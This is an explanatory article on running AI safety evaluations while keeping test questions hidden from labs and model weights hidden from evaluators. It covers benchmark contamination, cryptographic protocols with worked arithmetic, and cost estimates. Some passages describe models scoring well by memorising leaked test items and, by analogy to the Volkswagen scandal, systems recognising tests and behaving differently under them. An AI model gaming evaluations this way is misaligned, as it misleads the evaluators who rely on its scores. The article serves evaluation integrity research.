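# Running AI safety evaluations without exposing the test set or the model

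## Why do evaluators hide their questions and labs their models?

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can or will do something dangerous, such as explain how to culture a pathogen, break into a computer network, or encourage a user who talks of self-harm. The companies that build the most capable models (labs, for short) run these tests themselves and let some outsiders run them too, including government institutes and non-profit auditors. The most common type of test is a list of written questions. The evaluator puts each one to the model, grades the answers and reports a score.

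In an outside evaluation, the evaluator and the developer each have something they want to keep private. The evaluator has a held-out test set, questions kept from the developer so that the model cannot have trained on them. The developer has the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and the code that runs them can run the model. In a double-blind evaluation, the developer never sees the questions and the evaluator never sees the weights. Multiparty computation (MPC), a family of cryptographic protocols, seems well suited to this because it lets several parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn only the agreed output. Whether MPC or an alternative can work for a real safety test depends on what resources it needs, what information it leaks and whom each side still has to trust.

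### The path of one question

MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks (standardised tests), keeps a reserve of safety prompts that no model has processed. The prompts belong to the AILuminate benchmark and cover chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Suppose an evaluator sends a prompt from such a reserve to a proprietary model in the ordinary way, through the lab's application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software exchange text with a model on the lab's servers.

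The prompt travels encrypted from the evaluator's computer to the lab's server, so nobody tapping the line can read it. Software on the server then decrypts the prompt, splits it into tokens (word fragments, each with its own number) and runs them through the model's weights to produce an answer. The lab can therefore read both the question and the answer, and it can log them, pass them through a misuse filter or keep them for later study. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) treats this plain-text exposure as reason enough not to test a proprietary model through its owner's API. A lab may promise not to log anything, but the evaluator cannot check whether it keeps that promise.

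Some test authors already plan for this problem. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each for the second version of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract grid puzzles. They have run the "semi-private" set through commercial APIs and acknowledge that it may have leaked. They reserve the fully private set for scoring the final entries in their competition.

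Other researchers have been less careful. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, collected 255 papers from the first year of ChatGPT and judged 212 of them relevant. In 90 of those, about 42%, the researchers had entered their test questions through the ChatGPT website. OpenAI's policy at the time let it train on data from the website but not from the API. In total, the researchers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks, including almost all of the samples in more than half of the benchmarks. OpenAI could have trained on these samples, but the survey could not establish how many it used. Balloccu and colleagues add that questions entered in a chat window are hard to filter out afterwards, because users wrap them in instructions and often change the wording.

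### What leaked questions do to a score

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close variants of them, appear in a model's training data. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft Research proposal for private benchmarking, notes that even translated test questions can cause contamination.

The cleanest evidence on the effect of test set contamination comes from contaminating training data deliberately. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million weights, on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. They kept the total amount of text the same for each model size, so only the number of copies varied. With 10 copies or fewer, the models scored near the baseline, which is close to zero at these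 sizes. At around 100 copies, the score jumped to its ceiling. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, the gains vanished at every size because the models had memorised solutions rather than become better at mathematics.

The MATH test set is about 1.4 million tokens long and the largest model was trained on roughly 6.9 billion, so 100 copies make up about 2% of its training data. It seems unlikely that a single test would take up that share of a frontier model's pretraining data by accident, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that further training on fresh text weakened the effect. They also note that they tested only small models and one benchmark.

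Yet a far smaller dose left a mark on a finer measure, the loss, which records how badly a model predicts the reference solutions token by token. For each number of copies $R$, the experimenters fitted the loss $L$ to a curve that falls as training grows:

$$L = E_R + \frac{A_R}{C^{\alpha_R}}$$

Here $C$ is the computation spent on training, $A_R$ and $\alpha_R$ set how fast the loss falls, and $E_R$ is a floor that the loss stays above no matter how much computation is used. The floor fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.0347 with 316. Almost every model trained on even one copy reached a loss below the estimated floor for training with no copies. That floor is an extrapolation from five small models, so the comparison is better evidence that copies lower the loss than of how much they lower it.

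Copies of test questions also affect scores differently in fine-tuning, the later stage in which a lab trains an existing model further on a small, chosen set of examples. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on roughly 13,700 examples, including three copies of six benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, against 42.5% for the same model after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples. Three copies were enough to raise scores here, while ten had barely changed them in pretraining. Fine-tuning is the more worrying route for an evaluator because a few thousand logged questions could easily end up in a fine-tuning set.

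It is harder to establish whether the models people actually use are contaminated, because labs seldom publish their training data. Xu, Wang and colleagues made an early attempt in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024). They compared how well 31 models predicted the exact text of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, with how well the same models predicted paraphrases. A model that does much better on the original wording was probably trained on it. About half of the models showed signs of this, but mainly on the benchmarks' training portions, which are meant for training. Evidence on the test portions was thinner. The small model Qwen-1.8B correctly completed every sampled five-token run in 25 MATH test problems, compared with 223 problems from the GSM8K training portion. The method can also miss a model that was trained equally on both portions.

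By 2026 the evidence was more direct. SWE-bench Verified is a test of 500 real software bugs from public code. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI used one model to question three others, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, over 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the reference fix or the wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini did so in one case when given little more than the task's identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test.

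*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) covers four public base models, meaning models before fine-tuning, on 20 benchmarks. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a coding test, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. With every leaked item marked wrong, its average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first of the four to last. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. A ranking that changes this much is not much use for choosing between the models, even though the adjusted score is not an estimate of true ability. The model could surely have solved some of the leaked questions unaided, and the strict matching rule misses paraphrases.

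Not every safety benchmark finds signs of cheating. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a medical safety benchmark whose developers published 30% of the cases and kept 70% private. To learn what cheating would look like, they built two systems that exploited the published cases, one of them by pasting those cases and the experts' recommendations into the prompt. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the models under evaluation showed that gap. The developers could make this comparison only because they had kept cases private.

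Nearly all the other evidence comes from mathematics, coding and general knowledge. On a safety test, a model that had trained on questions about dangerous skills would look more dangerous than it is, while one that had learned to refuse a particular list of harmful requests would look safer than it is. The second model could still comply with harmful requests that weren't on the list.

### Other reasons to keep questions secret

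One reason evaluators hide their questions is that good ones take a lot of expert work to produce and lose their value once they leak. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three experts on each, to produce the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. When OpenAI later audited 138 of those 500 that one of its models often failed, it still found material flaws in 59.4% of them. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark were broken too.

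Some test questions are themselves hazardous. A test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon may have to include details that the evaluator would not want made public, and government experts who help write it may draw on classified knowledge.

Evaluators also hide their questions to keep labs from teaching to the test. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the cars recognised the official test from signs such as steering position and speed, and changed how the emission controls worked when no test was under way. They conclude that an evaluator may need to hide its methods and metrics as well as its questions.

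However, secrecy has limits. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given an ARC puzzle as grids of digits and, while solving it, referred to the digits by the benchmark's colour code, which the prompt had not mentioned. Chollet and colleagues infer that the training data contained plenty of ARC material. If the private puzzles resemble the public ones too closely, a model can be over-prepared for them even if none have leaked.

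### Why labs keep the weights

Labs keep their models' weights private partly to protect their investment. Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, based on 2024 estimates, and anyone who steals the weights gets the model without paying that cost. Labs also want to prevent misuse. They can filter requests and close accounts on their own servers, but a thief who runs the weights elsewhere avoids both controls and can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, which is partly why governments have come to treat the security of weights as a national security issue.

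Some evaluators want white-box access, meaning access to a model's internal activations, gradients or weights as well as its answers. Labs hesitate to grant it because an outsider might reconstruct parts of the model from this data. Even the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token can reveal details of its internal dimensions.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, an evaluator can download the model and test it on its own computers without revealing the questions. For proprietary models, Trask and colleagues report that direct access to weights tends to go to evaluators with close ties to the lab, such as its employees. They know of no case in which a lab gave an outside evaluator a readable copy of frontier weights to protect a benchmark.

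### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall and colleagues define this standoff in terms of a model owner $M$ and an evaluator $E$. Each has a private set, $P_M$ or $P_E$, of information it holds and wants to keep from the other. Each also has a required set, $R_M$ or $R_E$, of information the other holds that it may demand for the evaluation. A privacy problem exists when one side requires something the other wants to withhold, so that $P_M \cap R_E$ or $P_E \cap R_M$ is not empty. If both intersections are non-empty, the problem is mutual. "Information" includes access to a model or dataset, as well as assurances, such as the assurance that a secret has stayed secret.

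| | May need to know or obtain | May want to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Which version of the model it is testing; a version without safeguards; next-token probabilities; model internals; training data; architecture and training methods | Test questions; methods and metrics |
| Lab | That the evaluator stays within agreed bounds; that the evaluator's own security is sound | Weights and other internals; architecture; training data and methods; details of versions, sampling and safeguards |

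Hiding the questions from labs is easier than hiding the model from evaluators. Evaluators want access to many of the things that labs guard, and some kinds of test can't be done without it. Labs have no comparable need to read the questions. As Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge, a lab's interest in them is indirect, because it wants to know that the evaluator is keeping to the agreement and watching the traffic is the easy way to find out. If the lab could check this another way, it would have much less reason to read the questions. Labs currently have little reason to look for an alternative, since external evaluations rest on voluntary agreements and a lab that dislikes the terms can walk away.

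Bucknall and colleagues consider two objections to hiding the questions. The first is that secret tests escape scrutiny. The flaws in SWE-bench Verified lend this some support, because they were found in a test that anyone could read. Bucknall and colleagues answer that an accreditation body could vet evaluators, and that the degree of secrecy could depend on how sensitive the subject is. The second objection is that labs know their own models best and can help. After an outside audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more access and information, and accept that evaluators will sometimes rediscover what the lab already knows. The second objection seems stronger for open-ended probing, where a hint can save weeks, than for a fixed list of questions.

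### What a solution must deliver

For a fixed list, the notation of Rajore and colleagues makes the requirement exact. Let $M$ now stand for the model's architecture, $w$ for its weights, $x_1,\dots,x_t$ for the questions and $l_1,\dots,l_t$ for the correct answers. Set $z_i = 1$ if $M(w,x_i) = l_i$, and $z_i = 0$ otherwise. The score is

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} z_i$$

In a safety test with free-text answers, a grading rule that decides whether each answer is acceptable takes the place of the equality.

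A solution must compute this number correctly, by running the weights of the model the lab says it is submitting on the questions the evaluator chose and applying the agreed grading rule to every answer. (A correct score can still mislead if a lab tests many variants and publishes only the best.) The lab must learn nothing about the questions or the reference answers beyond what the agreed output implies. It therefore can't see the model's replies, since a reply about nerve agents would reveal what the question was about. The evaluator must learn nothing about $w$ beyond what the same output implies.

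When an evaluator tests a model through an ordinary API, the weights stay private but the lab can see the questions. If the lab hands over the weights instead, the evaluator can keep the questions private but gains access to the model. When both are hidden, neither side can watch the whole test run, which is the simplest way to check the result.

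## How can two parties compute a test score without showing each other their inputs?

If both sides completely trusted the same outsider, the lab could hand over its weights, the evaluator could hand over the questions and reference answers, and the outsider could run the test, announce the score and delete everything else. Multi-party computation (MPC) replaces the outsider with a protocol, a fixed sequence of calculations that the two sides run on their own computers and messages that they send each other.

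*Protocols for Secure Computations* (Yao, 1982) posed the problem with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing anything else about their wealth. Yao proved that two parties can compute any yes-or-no function of their private inputs this way, provided that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. *How to Play Any Mental Game* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1987) gave a general method for turning any computation, among any number of parties, into such a protocol.

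For a test with a fixed answer key, the function computes the model's accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly. The lab supplies the weights $w$, and the evaluator supplies the questions $x$ and the correct answers (labels) $l$.

*Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (2018) proposed this calculation for the sale of a model. It protects the seller too, because the buyer can't tune the test to the weak points of a model it never sees, though the buyer can still write a hard test. In *Blind Justice* (2018), the two parties are a regulator and a company with a model, and one of the functions they compute checks the model's fairness.

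*A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) defines a protocol as secure if a cheater can achieve nothing with it that they couldn't also achieve if a trusted outsider did the computation. To prove this, cryptographers write a simulator, a program that receives only one party's input and output and produces a fake record of the messages that party would have seen. If no feasible test can distinguish the fake record from a real one, the real messages give the party nothing useful beyond its own input and output, because it could have made them up itself.

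### Splitting a number into shares

Many protocols start with secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking pieces that reveal it only when combined. For example, a model might have a single weight, 5, and a question might be a single number, 7. The parties calculate modulo 101, so they use only the whole numbers from 0 to 100 and start again at 0 after 100.

The lab picks a random number, 40, and keeps it as its share of the weight. It sends the evaluator the other share, 66, because $40+66=106$, which is 5 modulo 101. The evaluator learns nothing about the weight from the 66, because all 101 possible weights are still equally likely. For example, the weight would be 0 if the lab's share were 35, and 1 if it were 36. The evaluator splits its 7 in the same way, sending 90 to the lab and keeping 18.

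The parties can add the two hidden numbers without exchanging any messages. Working modulo 101, the lab adds its shares and gets $40+90=29$, and the evaluator adds its own and gets $66+18=84$. These are shares of 12, the correct sum. Multiplying a hidden number by a public one also requires no messages, since each party multiplies its own share by the public number.

### Multiplying two hidden numbers

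Multiplication is harder because the product $(40+66)(90+18)$ contains terms such as $40\times 18$, in which each party holds one of the factors. Evans and colleagues describe a solution that the cryptographer Donald Beaver published in the early 1990s. Before the test, the parties obtain shares of a multiplication triple, made up of two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c$. Here $a=12$, $b=30$ and $c=57$, since $12\times 30=360$, which is 57 modulo 101.

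| | Hidden value | Lab's share | Evaluator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight $w$ | 5 | 40 | 66 |
| Question $x$ | 7 | 90 | 18 |
| $a$ | 12 | 70 | 43 |
| $b$ | 30 | 55 | 76 |
| $c$ | 57 | 81 | 77 |

The lab knows the 5 and the evaluator knows the 7, but neither knows 12, 30 or 57. The multiplication then takes three steps:

1. Each party subtracts its share of $a$ from its share of $w$. The lab gets 71 and the evaluator gets 23. They send each other these results and add them, which gives $d=w-a=94$.
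2. They do the same with $x$ and $b$. The lab's 35 and the evaluator's 43 give $e=x-b=78$. (They can send these in the same message as the numbers in step 1.)
3. Each party uses $d$, $e$ and its own shares to calculate a share of the product.

The last step works because $w=d+a$ and $x=e+b$, so that

$$wx=(d+a)(e+b)=de+d\,b+e\,a+c.$$

Both parties know $d$ and $e$, and each has a share of $a$, $b$ and $c$. One of them, here the lab, also adds the public term $de$. The lab calculates $94\times78+94\times55+78\times70+81$, which is 65 modulo 101. The evaluator calculates $94\times76+78\times43+77$, which is 71 modulo 101. The sum of 65 and 71 is 136, which is 35 modulo 101, the product of 5 and 7.

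Neither party learns anything about the other's input from the opened numbers, 94 and 78. The evaluator sees that $w-a=94$, but it doesn't know $a$. A weight of 5 fits if $a$ is 12, a weight of 6 fits if $a$ is 13, and a weight of 50 fits if $a$ is 57. Every weight matches exactly one value of $a$, and the evaluator has no reason to think one value is more likely than another, so more computing power wouldn't help it find the weight. In the same way, $b$ hides the question from the lab.

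This protection holds only if each mask hides a single number. Suppose the lab had a second weight, 9, and the parties masked it with the same 12. They would open 98, and the evaluator could subtract 94 to learn that the two weights differ by 4. The parties therefore need a fresh triple for every new multiplication.

The two parties must also keep the product in shares. If they revealed the product, 35, the evaluator could divide it by its own input, 7, and learn that the model's weight is 5. In a full test, every intermediate result stays split between the two computers, and only the final score is revealed.

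### From one multiplication to a transformer

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, is a stack of similar layers that each multiply large matrices and apply a few non-linear functions to the results. The multiplication trick also works for matrices, with a random matrix masking each real one. The parties send all the masked entries at once, so a matrix product takes one round (a single exchange of messages) regardless of the matrices' size, although larger matrices require sending more data.

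*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems for running transformers on hidden data. Matrix products take up most of the computing time in ordinary use, but with cryptography the non-linear functions become the bottleneck because secret shares are suited only to addition and multiplication.

Weights are fractions and often negative, but shares are whole numbers, so the parties use fixed-point numbers. With 8 fractional bits, they multiply every value by $2^8=256$ and round it, so 1.5 becomes 384 and 0.25 becomes 64. Negative values are represented by the upper half of the range, just as 94 can stand for $-7$ modulo 101. Real systems work modulo a large power of two, which suits computer hardware.

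The product of 384 and 64 is 24,576, which is too large by a factor of 256, so the parties have to scale it down to 96, the fixed-point form of 0.375. They can't reliably do this by cutting the last 8 bits off their shares, because the sum of the shares may exceed the modulus and neither party can see whether it does. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) count this rescaling and the non-linear functions among the main remaining sources of overhead in secure inference on graphics processors.

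Softmax shows why the non-linear functions take so much work. It turns a list of raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and a transformer uses it to decide how much attention each token should pay to the others. *SecMoE* (2026), a system for running one type of transformer on hidden data, uses the standard formula:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(x)_i=\frac{\exp\big(x_i-\max(x)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(x_j-\max(x)\big)}$$

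To find the maximum, the parties can compare the hidden scores in pairs, keeping the larger of each pair, until one remains. With 1,024 scores, this takes ten rounds, and each comparison is itself a small protocol. They must then approximate the exponentials and do a division. The other non-linear steps raise similar problems. GELU applies a smooth curve to each number, and layer normalisation, which brings a list of numbers to a common average and spread, requires an inverse square root.

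A common solution is to split the input range into intervals and replace the curve in each one with a simple polynomial, which needs only additions and multiplications. The parties must then pick the right polynomial without learning which interval the hidden number is in.

Suppose they want to know whether the hidden product from the example, 35, is below 50. Ma and colleagues use a random mask $r$, say 80, which neither party knows. The parties open the masked value $\hat{x}=35+80$, which is 14 modulo 101. For a threshold $\beta$ and modulus $N$, they can then use the rule

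$$[x<\beta]=[\hat{x}<\theta]\oplus[\hat{x}<r]\oplus[r+\beta\ge N],\qquad \theta=(r+\beta)\bmod N.$$

Each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false, and $\oplus$ gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Here $\theta$ is 29 and all three brackets are 1, so the result is 1, which is correct because 35 is below 50. If the hidden number were 70, the masked value would be 49 and the brackets would be 0, 1 and 1, giving 0. Neither party sees the brackets or the result. Each holds a key, prepared in advance, that turns the public 14 into a share of the answer without revealing $r$ or $\theta$.

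Approximations concern an evaluator because they change the model being tested. Das and colleagues class only 7 of the 62 systems as exact, while 40 approximate some functions and 14 modify the model itself. Good approximations may hardly affect the answers, and Ma and colleagues report no loss of accuracy compared with an earlier secure system. Still, the score is for the approximate version, and the lab and the evaluator could check how far that version departs from the original by running public questions through both.

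### Grading the answers and releasing the score

At the end of a multiple-choice question, the parties have shares of the model's score for each option. Another knockout tournament gives them shares of the winning option's number. The evaluator has already split the correct option's number into shares, so each party can subtract its share of the correct number from its share of the winning number on its own computer. A further hidden test checks whether the difference between the two numbers is zero and gives the parties shares of $z_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

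Each party keeps a running total of its own shares of $z_i$, without revealing any individual share. Suppose that after 60 questions the lab's total is 88 and the evaluator's is 58. They exchange these totals and add them to get 146, which is 45 modulo 101. The model therefore answered 45 of the 60 questions correctly, an accuracy of 75%.

They can agree to reveal even less. Microsoft's *EzPC*, a software framework that compiles ordinary model code into MPC protocols, illustrates model testing with the yes-or-no question of whether accuracy is above 70%. The parties would compare the hidden total with 42 and reveal only the answer. They can also choose whether one or both of them receive the result.

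Scoring a written answer takes more work. The model produces text one token at a time, so the parties must run it again for every token and feed each hidden token back in. They also need a grading rule they can compute on shares, which for free text may mean running a second model as the grader.

### Parties that follow the protocol and parties that cheat

In the example above, the lab could have raised its score by sending 98 instead of 88. The total would have come to 55 out of 60, and the evaluator could not have noticed, because 98 looks as random as 88. Whether a protocol prevents this depends on the kind of adversary its designers assumed.

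A semi-honest adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. Goldreich and colleagues introduced this idea, calling such an adversary "passive", and gave the example of someone who respects the result of an election but wants to find out who voted for whom. A malicious adversary may depart from the protocol in any way, whether to learn secrets or to change the result.

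Semi-honest security addresses one of the evaluator's main worries, that the lab will leak the test questions or train on them by accident. A lab that follows the protocol never has a readable copy of the questions. Evans and colleagues note that this kind of security suits parties who can be trusted to act honestly but can't guarantee that nobody will break into their stored data later. It does not protect the evaluator from a lab that wants to inflate its score.

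Protecting against malicious parties requires extra steps. A common method attaches a tag to every hidden number, equal to the number multiplied by a secret key that the parties also hold only in shares. A lab that added 10 to its share of the total would have to adjust the tag to match, and it couldn't do so without guessing the key. Few transformer systems include such protection. Das and colleagues found that 55 of the 62 systems assume semi-honest parties and 4 protect against malicious ones, with 3 unclear. Rajore and colleagues acknowledge that the most efficient systems, including the one they use, assume semi-honest parties.

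Some limits apply to every protocol. Goldreich and colleagues proved that parties can compute any function despite any number of passive adversaries, or despite malicious ones that make up less than half of the group. With only two parties, a single cheat leaves no honest majority. In a web summary, *How to Solve any Multi-Party Protocol Problem*, they explain that protocols can still protect the inputs in that case, but a cheat can halt the run and deny the others the result, though it gets caught doing so. A lab that learned of a bad score first could therefore stop the run before the evaluator received it. Yao also pointed out that no protocol can stop a party from behaving as though it had a different input, so the lab could enter the weights of a better-behaved model unless the parties add a separate check.

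### The main families of protocol

The worked example uses two-party secret sharing. Its advantage is that the lab and the evaluator don't need anyone else. However, their two computers must stay in constant contact, because the number of rounds of communication grows with the number of steps that depend on one another. They also need triples, which they can make themselves with more demanding cryptography. One tool for this is oblivious transfer, in which one party offers two messages and the other reads one of them, without the sender finding out which. Goldreich and colleagues built their protocol on oblivious transfer.

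If a third organisation joins, multiplication becomes simpler. In a method from 1988 that Evans and colleagues describe, the lab hides its 5 as the starting height of a randomly chosen line, say $5+3u$. It keeps the height at $u=1$, which is 8, and gives 11 and 14, the heights at $u=2$ and $u=3$, to the evaluator and the third organisation. A single point reveals nothing about where the line starts. The evaluator hides its 7 with the line $7+2u$, whose heights are 9, 11 and 13. Each party multiplies its two numbers, and the results are 72, 20 and 81 modulo 101. These lie on a curve whose starting height is the product, and a fixed formula recovers it:

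$$3\times72-3\times20+81=237\equiv35 \pmod{101}$$

In the actual protocol, each party first splits its result with a fresh line, so nobody sees the others' results and the 35 stays hidden. The parties need no triples. Three-party systems such as PUMA use a related form of sharing. Any two of the three parties can recover everything by pooling their points, so the lab and the evaluator must each trust the third organisation not to do this with the other.

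Function secret sharing, the technique behind the keys in the comparison with 50, splits a function instead of a number. Each party gets a key that produces a share of the function's result on a public, masked input. The systems SIGMA and FuseFSS use such keys to reduce the number of messages. Both rely on a dealer, who prepares the keys, masks and triples before the test and takes no part in it. The dealer never receives the weights or the questions but knows the masks. If the dealer told the lab that $r$ was 80, the lab could turn the public 14 back into 35. The parties also have to store a large set of keys and replace it after each run of the model. By default, Ma and colleagues treat the model as public and hide only the user's input, so a double-blind evaluation would have to combine their method with matrix products on secret-shared weights.

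Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on data while it stays encrypted. The evaluator encrypts its questions and sends them to the lab, which runs the model on them without being able to read them and returns an encrypted result that only the evaluator can decrypt. For the evaluator to learn only the score, it must also send the correct answers in encrypted form, and the lab must do the grading before it returns anything. This approach avoids the long exchange of messages but requires a lot of computing. The encrypted data are much larger than the originals, and each multiplication adds noise to them. After a limited number of multiplications in a row, the lab has to run a computationally heavy refresh step called bootstrapping, or the result becomes unreadable. Das and colleagues point out that different functions are difficult in the two approaches. GELU requires a lot of communication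 in MPC but is fairly easy under encryption, where layer normalisation is harder.

Hybrid systems such as Iron, BOLT and BumbleBee use homomorphic encryption for the matrix products and secret sharing for the non-linear functions. To switch from encryption to shares, the evaluator sends an encrypted 7, and the lab multiplies it by 5, adds a random 60 and returns the result. The evaluator decrypts it to get 95, and the lab keeps $-60$, which is 41 modulo 101. These are shares of 35, because $95+41=136$, which is 35 modulo 101. Hybrid systems don't need a dealer or a third organisation, but they need powerful computers and a good connection. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 24 use MPC alone, 17 use homomorphic encryption and 19 are hybrids.

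### What stays visible

All of these methods hide the weights, but most reveal the architecture, meaning the number and type of layers and how they connect. Both parties need to know the architecture because they have to carry out the same steps in the same order. Rajore and colleagues state this as an assumption of MPC in general. Das and colleagues add that matrix dimensions and the length of each input usually remain visible, and Ma and colleagues treat the number and size of the hidden comparisons as public.

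Revealing the architecture is a concession for a lab, since Bucknall and colleagues list it among the things labs may want to withhold. In theory, the parties could hide it by running a universal circuit, which takes the description of another circuit as one of its inputs, but this would make an already slow calculation slower. Homomorphic encryption can conceal more, because the lab does the calculation alone and the evaluator doesn't need to follow each step.

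Mixture-of-experts models pose an additional problem because they send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts, and the choice depends on the question. A lab that could see which experts were active would learn something about the question. The parties can hide the choice by running every expert, but the work then grows with the number of experts. *SecMoE* instead has the parties select the experts in hidden form before the main calculation. Its running time stayed roughly flat between 8 and 128 experts, while that of two earlier systems rose quickly.

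The evaluator also reveals to the lab how many questions there are and how many tokens each one contains. The evaluator can hide the individual lengths by padding every question to the length of the longest, but then the parties have to process the padding as if it were text.

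## What would a cryptographic evaluation of a large model cost?

Rajore and colleagues appear to have been the first to measure the resources a benchmark run uses under MPC. They ran four public models on public test sets in three ways: without encryption on a single machine, inside a secure enclave (memory that the hardware encrypts), and under MPC between two machines, one acting for the lab and one for the evaluator. Each machine was a rented server with an Nvidia H100 graphics processor (GPU), 40 processor cores and 320 GB of memory. A 24 Gbps link connected the two.

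| Model and test | Samples | Readable, per sample | Enclave, per sample | MPC, per sample | MPC traffic, whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base on SST2 (sentiment) | 1,821 | 0.0014 s | 0.0016 s | 1.32 s | 1,442 GB |
| Airavata on IndicXNLI (Indian languages) | 5,010 | 0.0083 s | 0.0085 s | 12.16 s | 75,711 GB |
| Llama2-7B on LAMBADA (next word) | 5,153 | 0.0530 s | 0.0535 s | 12.27 s | 198,997 GB |
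| VGG16 on ImageNet (images) | 10,000 | 0.0006 s | 0.0006 s | 0.33 s | 3,167 GB |

Llama2-7B is an open model from Meta with 7 billion weights, and LAMBADA is a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Each passage took about 230 times as long under MPC as in readable form. At that rate, the full test takes about 17.5 hours instead of less than five minutes, a delay an evaluator could accept.

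The traffic figure, which works out to 38.6 GB per passage, is harder to interpret. Airavata took almost the same time per sample with only 15 GB. A 24 Gbps link carries 3 GB per second in each direction, so it could move 38.6 GB in 12.27 seconds only if the figure counts traffic in both directions.

The MPC runs used SIGMA, the system based on function secret sharing. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) had already reported tests of it on an older type of GPU, with a 9.4 Gbps link and inputs of 128 tokens. Llama2-7B took 23 seconds and 12 GB of traffic, and Llama2-13B took 38 seconds and 19 GB. The approximations reduced accuracy only slightly, since Llama2-7B scored 69.92% on LAMBADA with SIGMA and 70.17% without it. These times exclude the dealer's preparation of the keys.

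LAMBADA also requires about as little computation as a language test can. It needs one forward pass (one run of the input through all the model's layers) per question, while a test with written answers needs one for every token the model writes.

### Stuck at 13 billion weights

SIGMA's run of a 13-billion-weight model is still the largest under conventional cryptographic protection. Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems and found that the largest model run this way had 0.34 billion weights in 2022, 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024, with no increase since. Over the same period, the largest public models passed a trillion weights.

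Two systems in the review ran models with more than 13 billion weights, but with concessions. CryptoMoE ran a mixture-of-experts model with 16.4 billion weights, of which only about 2.8 billion are active for any one token. FLUTE ran a model with 70 billion weights but encrypted only part of it.

The review collected papers until July 2026, and later work hasn't changed its findings much. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) runs an 8-billion-weight model entirely under homomorphic encryption. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, notes that most evaluations of cryptographic inference use models no larger than BERT, a family of language models with at most a few hundred million weights.

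Even the 13 billion figure is generous, because the yearly records come from systems with different conditions. The 2022 record was a complete two-party run, the 2023 record used three parties, and SIGMA's record relies on a dealer and leaves out the preparation. The record for a complete two-party run is smaller.

### What a larger model would cost

To estimate the cost for larger models, Das and colleagues gathered 256 measurements from 20 systems. They assumed that cost rises as a power of the number of weights $P$:

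$$\text{cost}(P)=\text{cost}(P_0)\left(\frac{P}{P_0}\right)^{\beta}$$

Here $P_0$ is the size of a model whose resource use has been measured, and the exponent $\beta$ sets how steeply that use rises with model size. For SIGMA's keys, $\beta$ is 0.72. The keys for one pass of the 13-billion-weight model take up 419 GB, so the keys for a 70-billion-weight model would take up about $419\times(70/13)^{0.72}\approx1{,}400$ GB.

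The table gives projections for one system from each of four families. NEXUS, the only one not described earlier, uses homomorphic encryption alone and handles queries in batches of 32. For comparison, an unencrypted 70-billion-weight model produces a token in tens of milliseconds.

| System and conditions | Published, 7–13 billion weights | Projected, 70 billion | Projected, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
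| SIGMA: function secret sharing, dealer, preparation not timed | 23–38 s, 12–19 GB, 255–419 GB of keys | 115 s, 58 GB, 1.4 TB of keys | 384 s, 188 GB, 4.9 TB of keys |
| PUMA: three-party secret sharing, 20 Gbps link | 164 s, 2.1 GB | 27 min, 21 GB | 2.6 h, 119 GB |
| BumbleBee: two-party hybrid, no GPUs | 832 s, 5.6 GB | 2.3 h, 18 GB | 13 h, 43 GB |
| NEXUS: per query in a batch of 32, four GPUs | 52 s | 7.6 min | 44 min |
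| NEXUS: a single query | 28 min | 4 h | 23 h |

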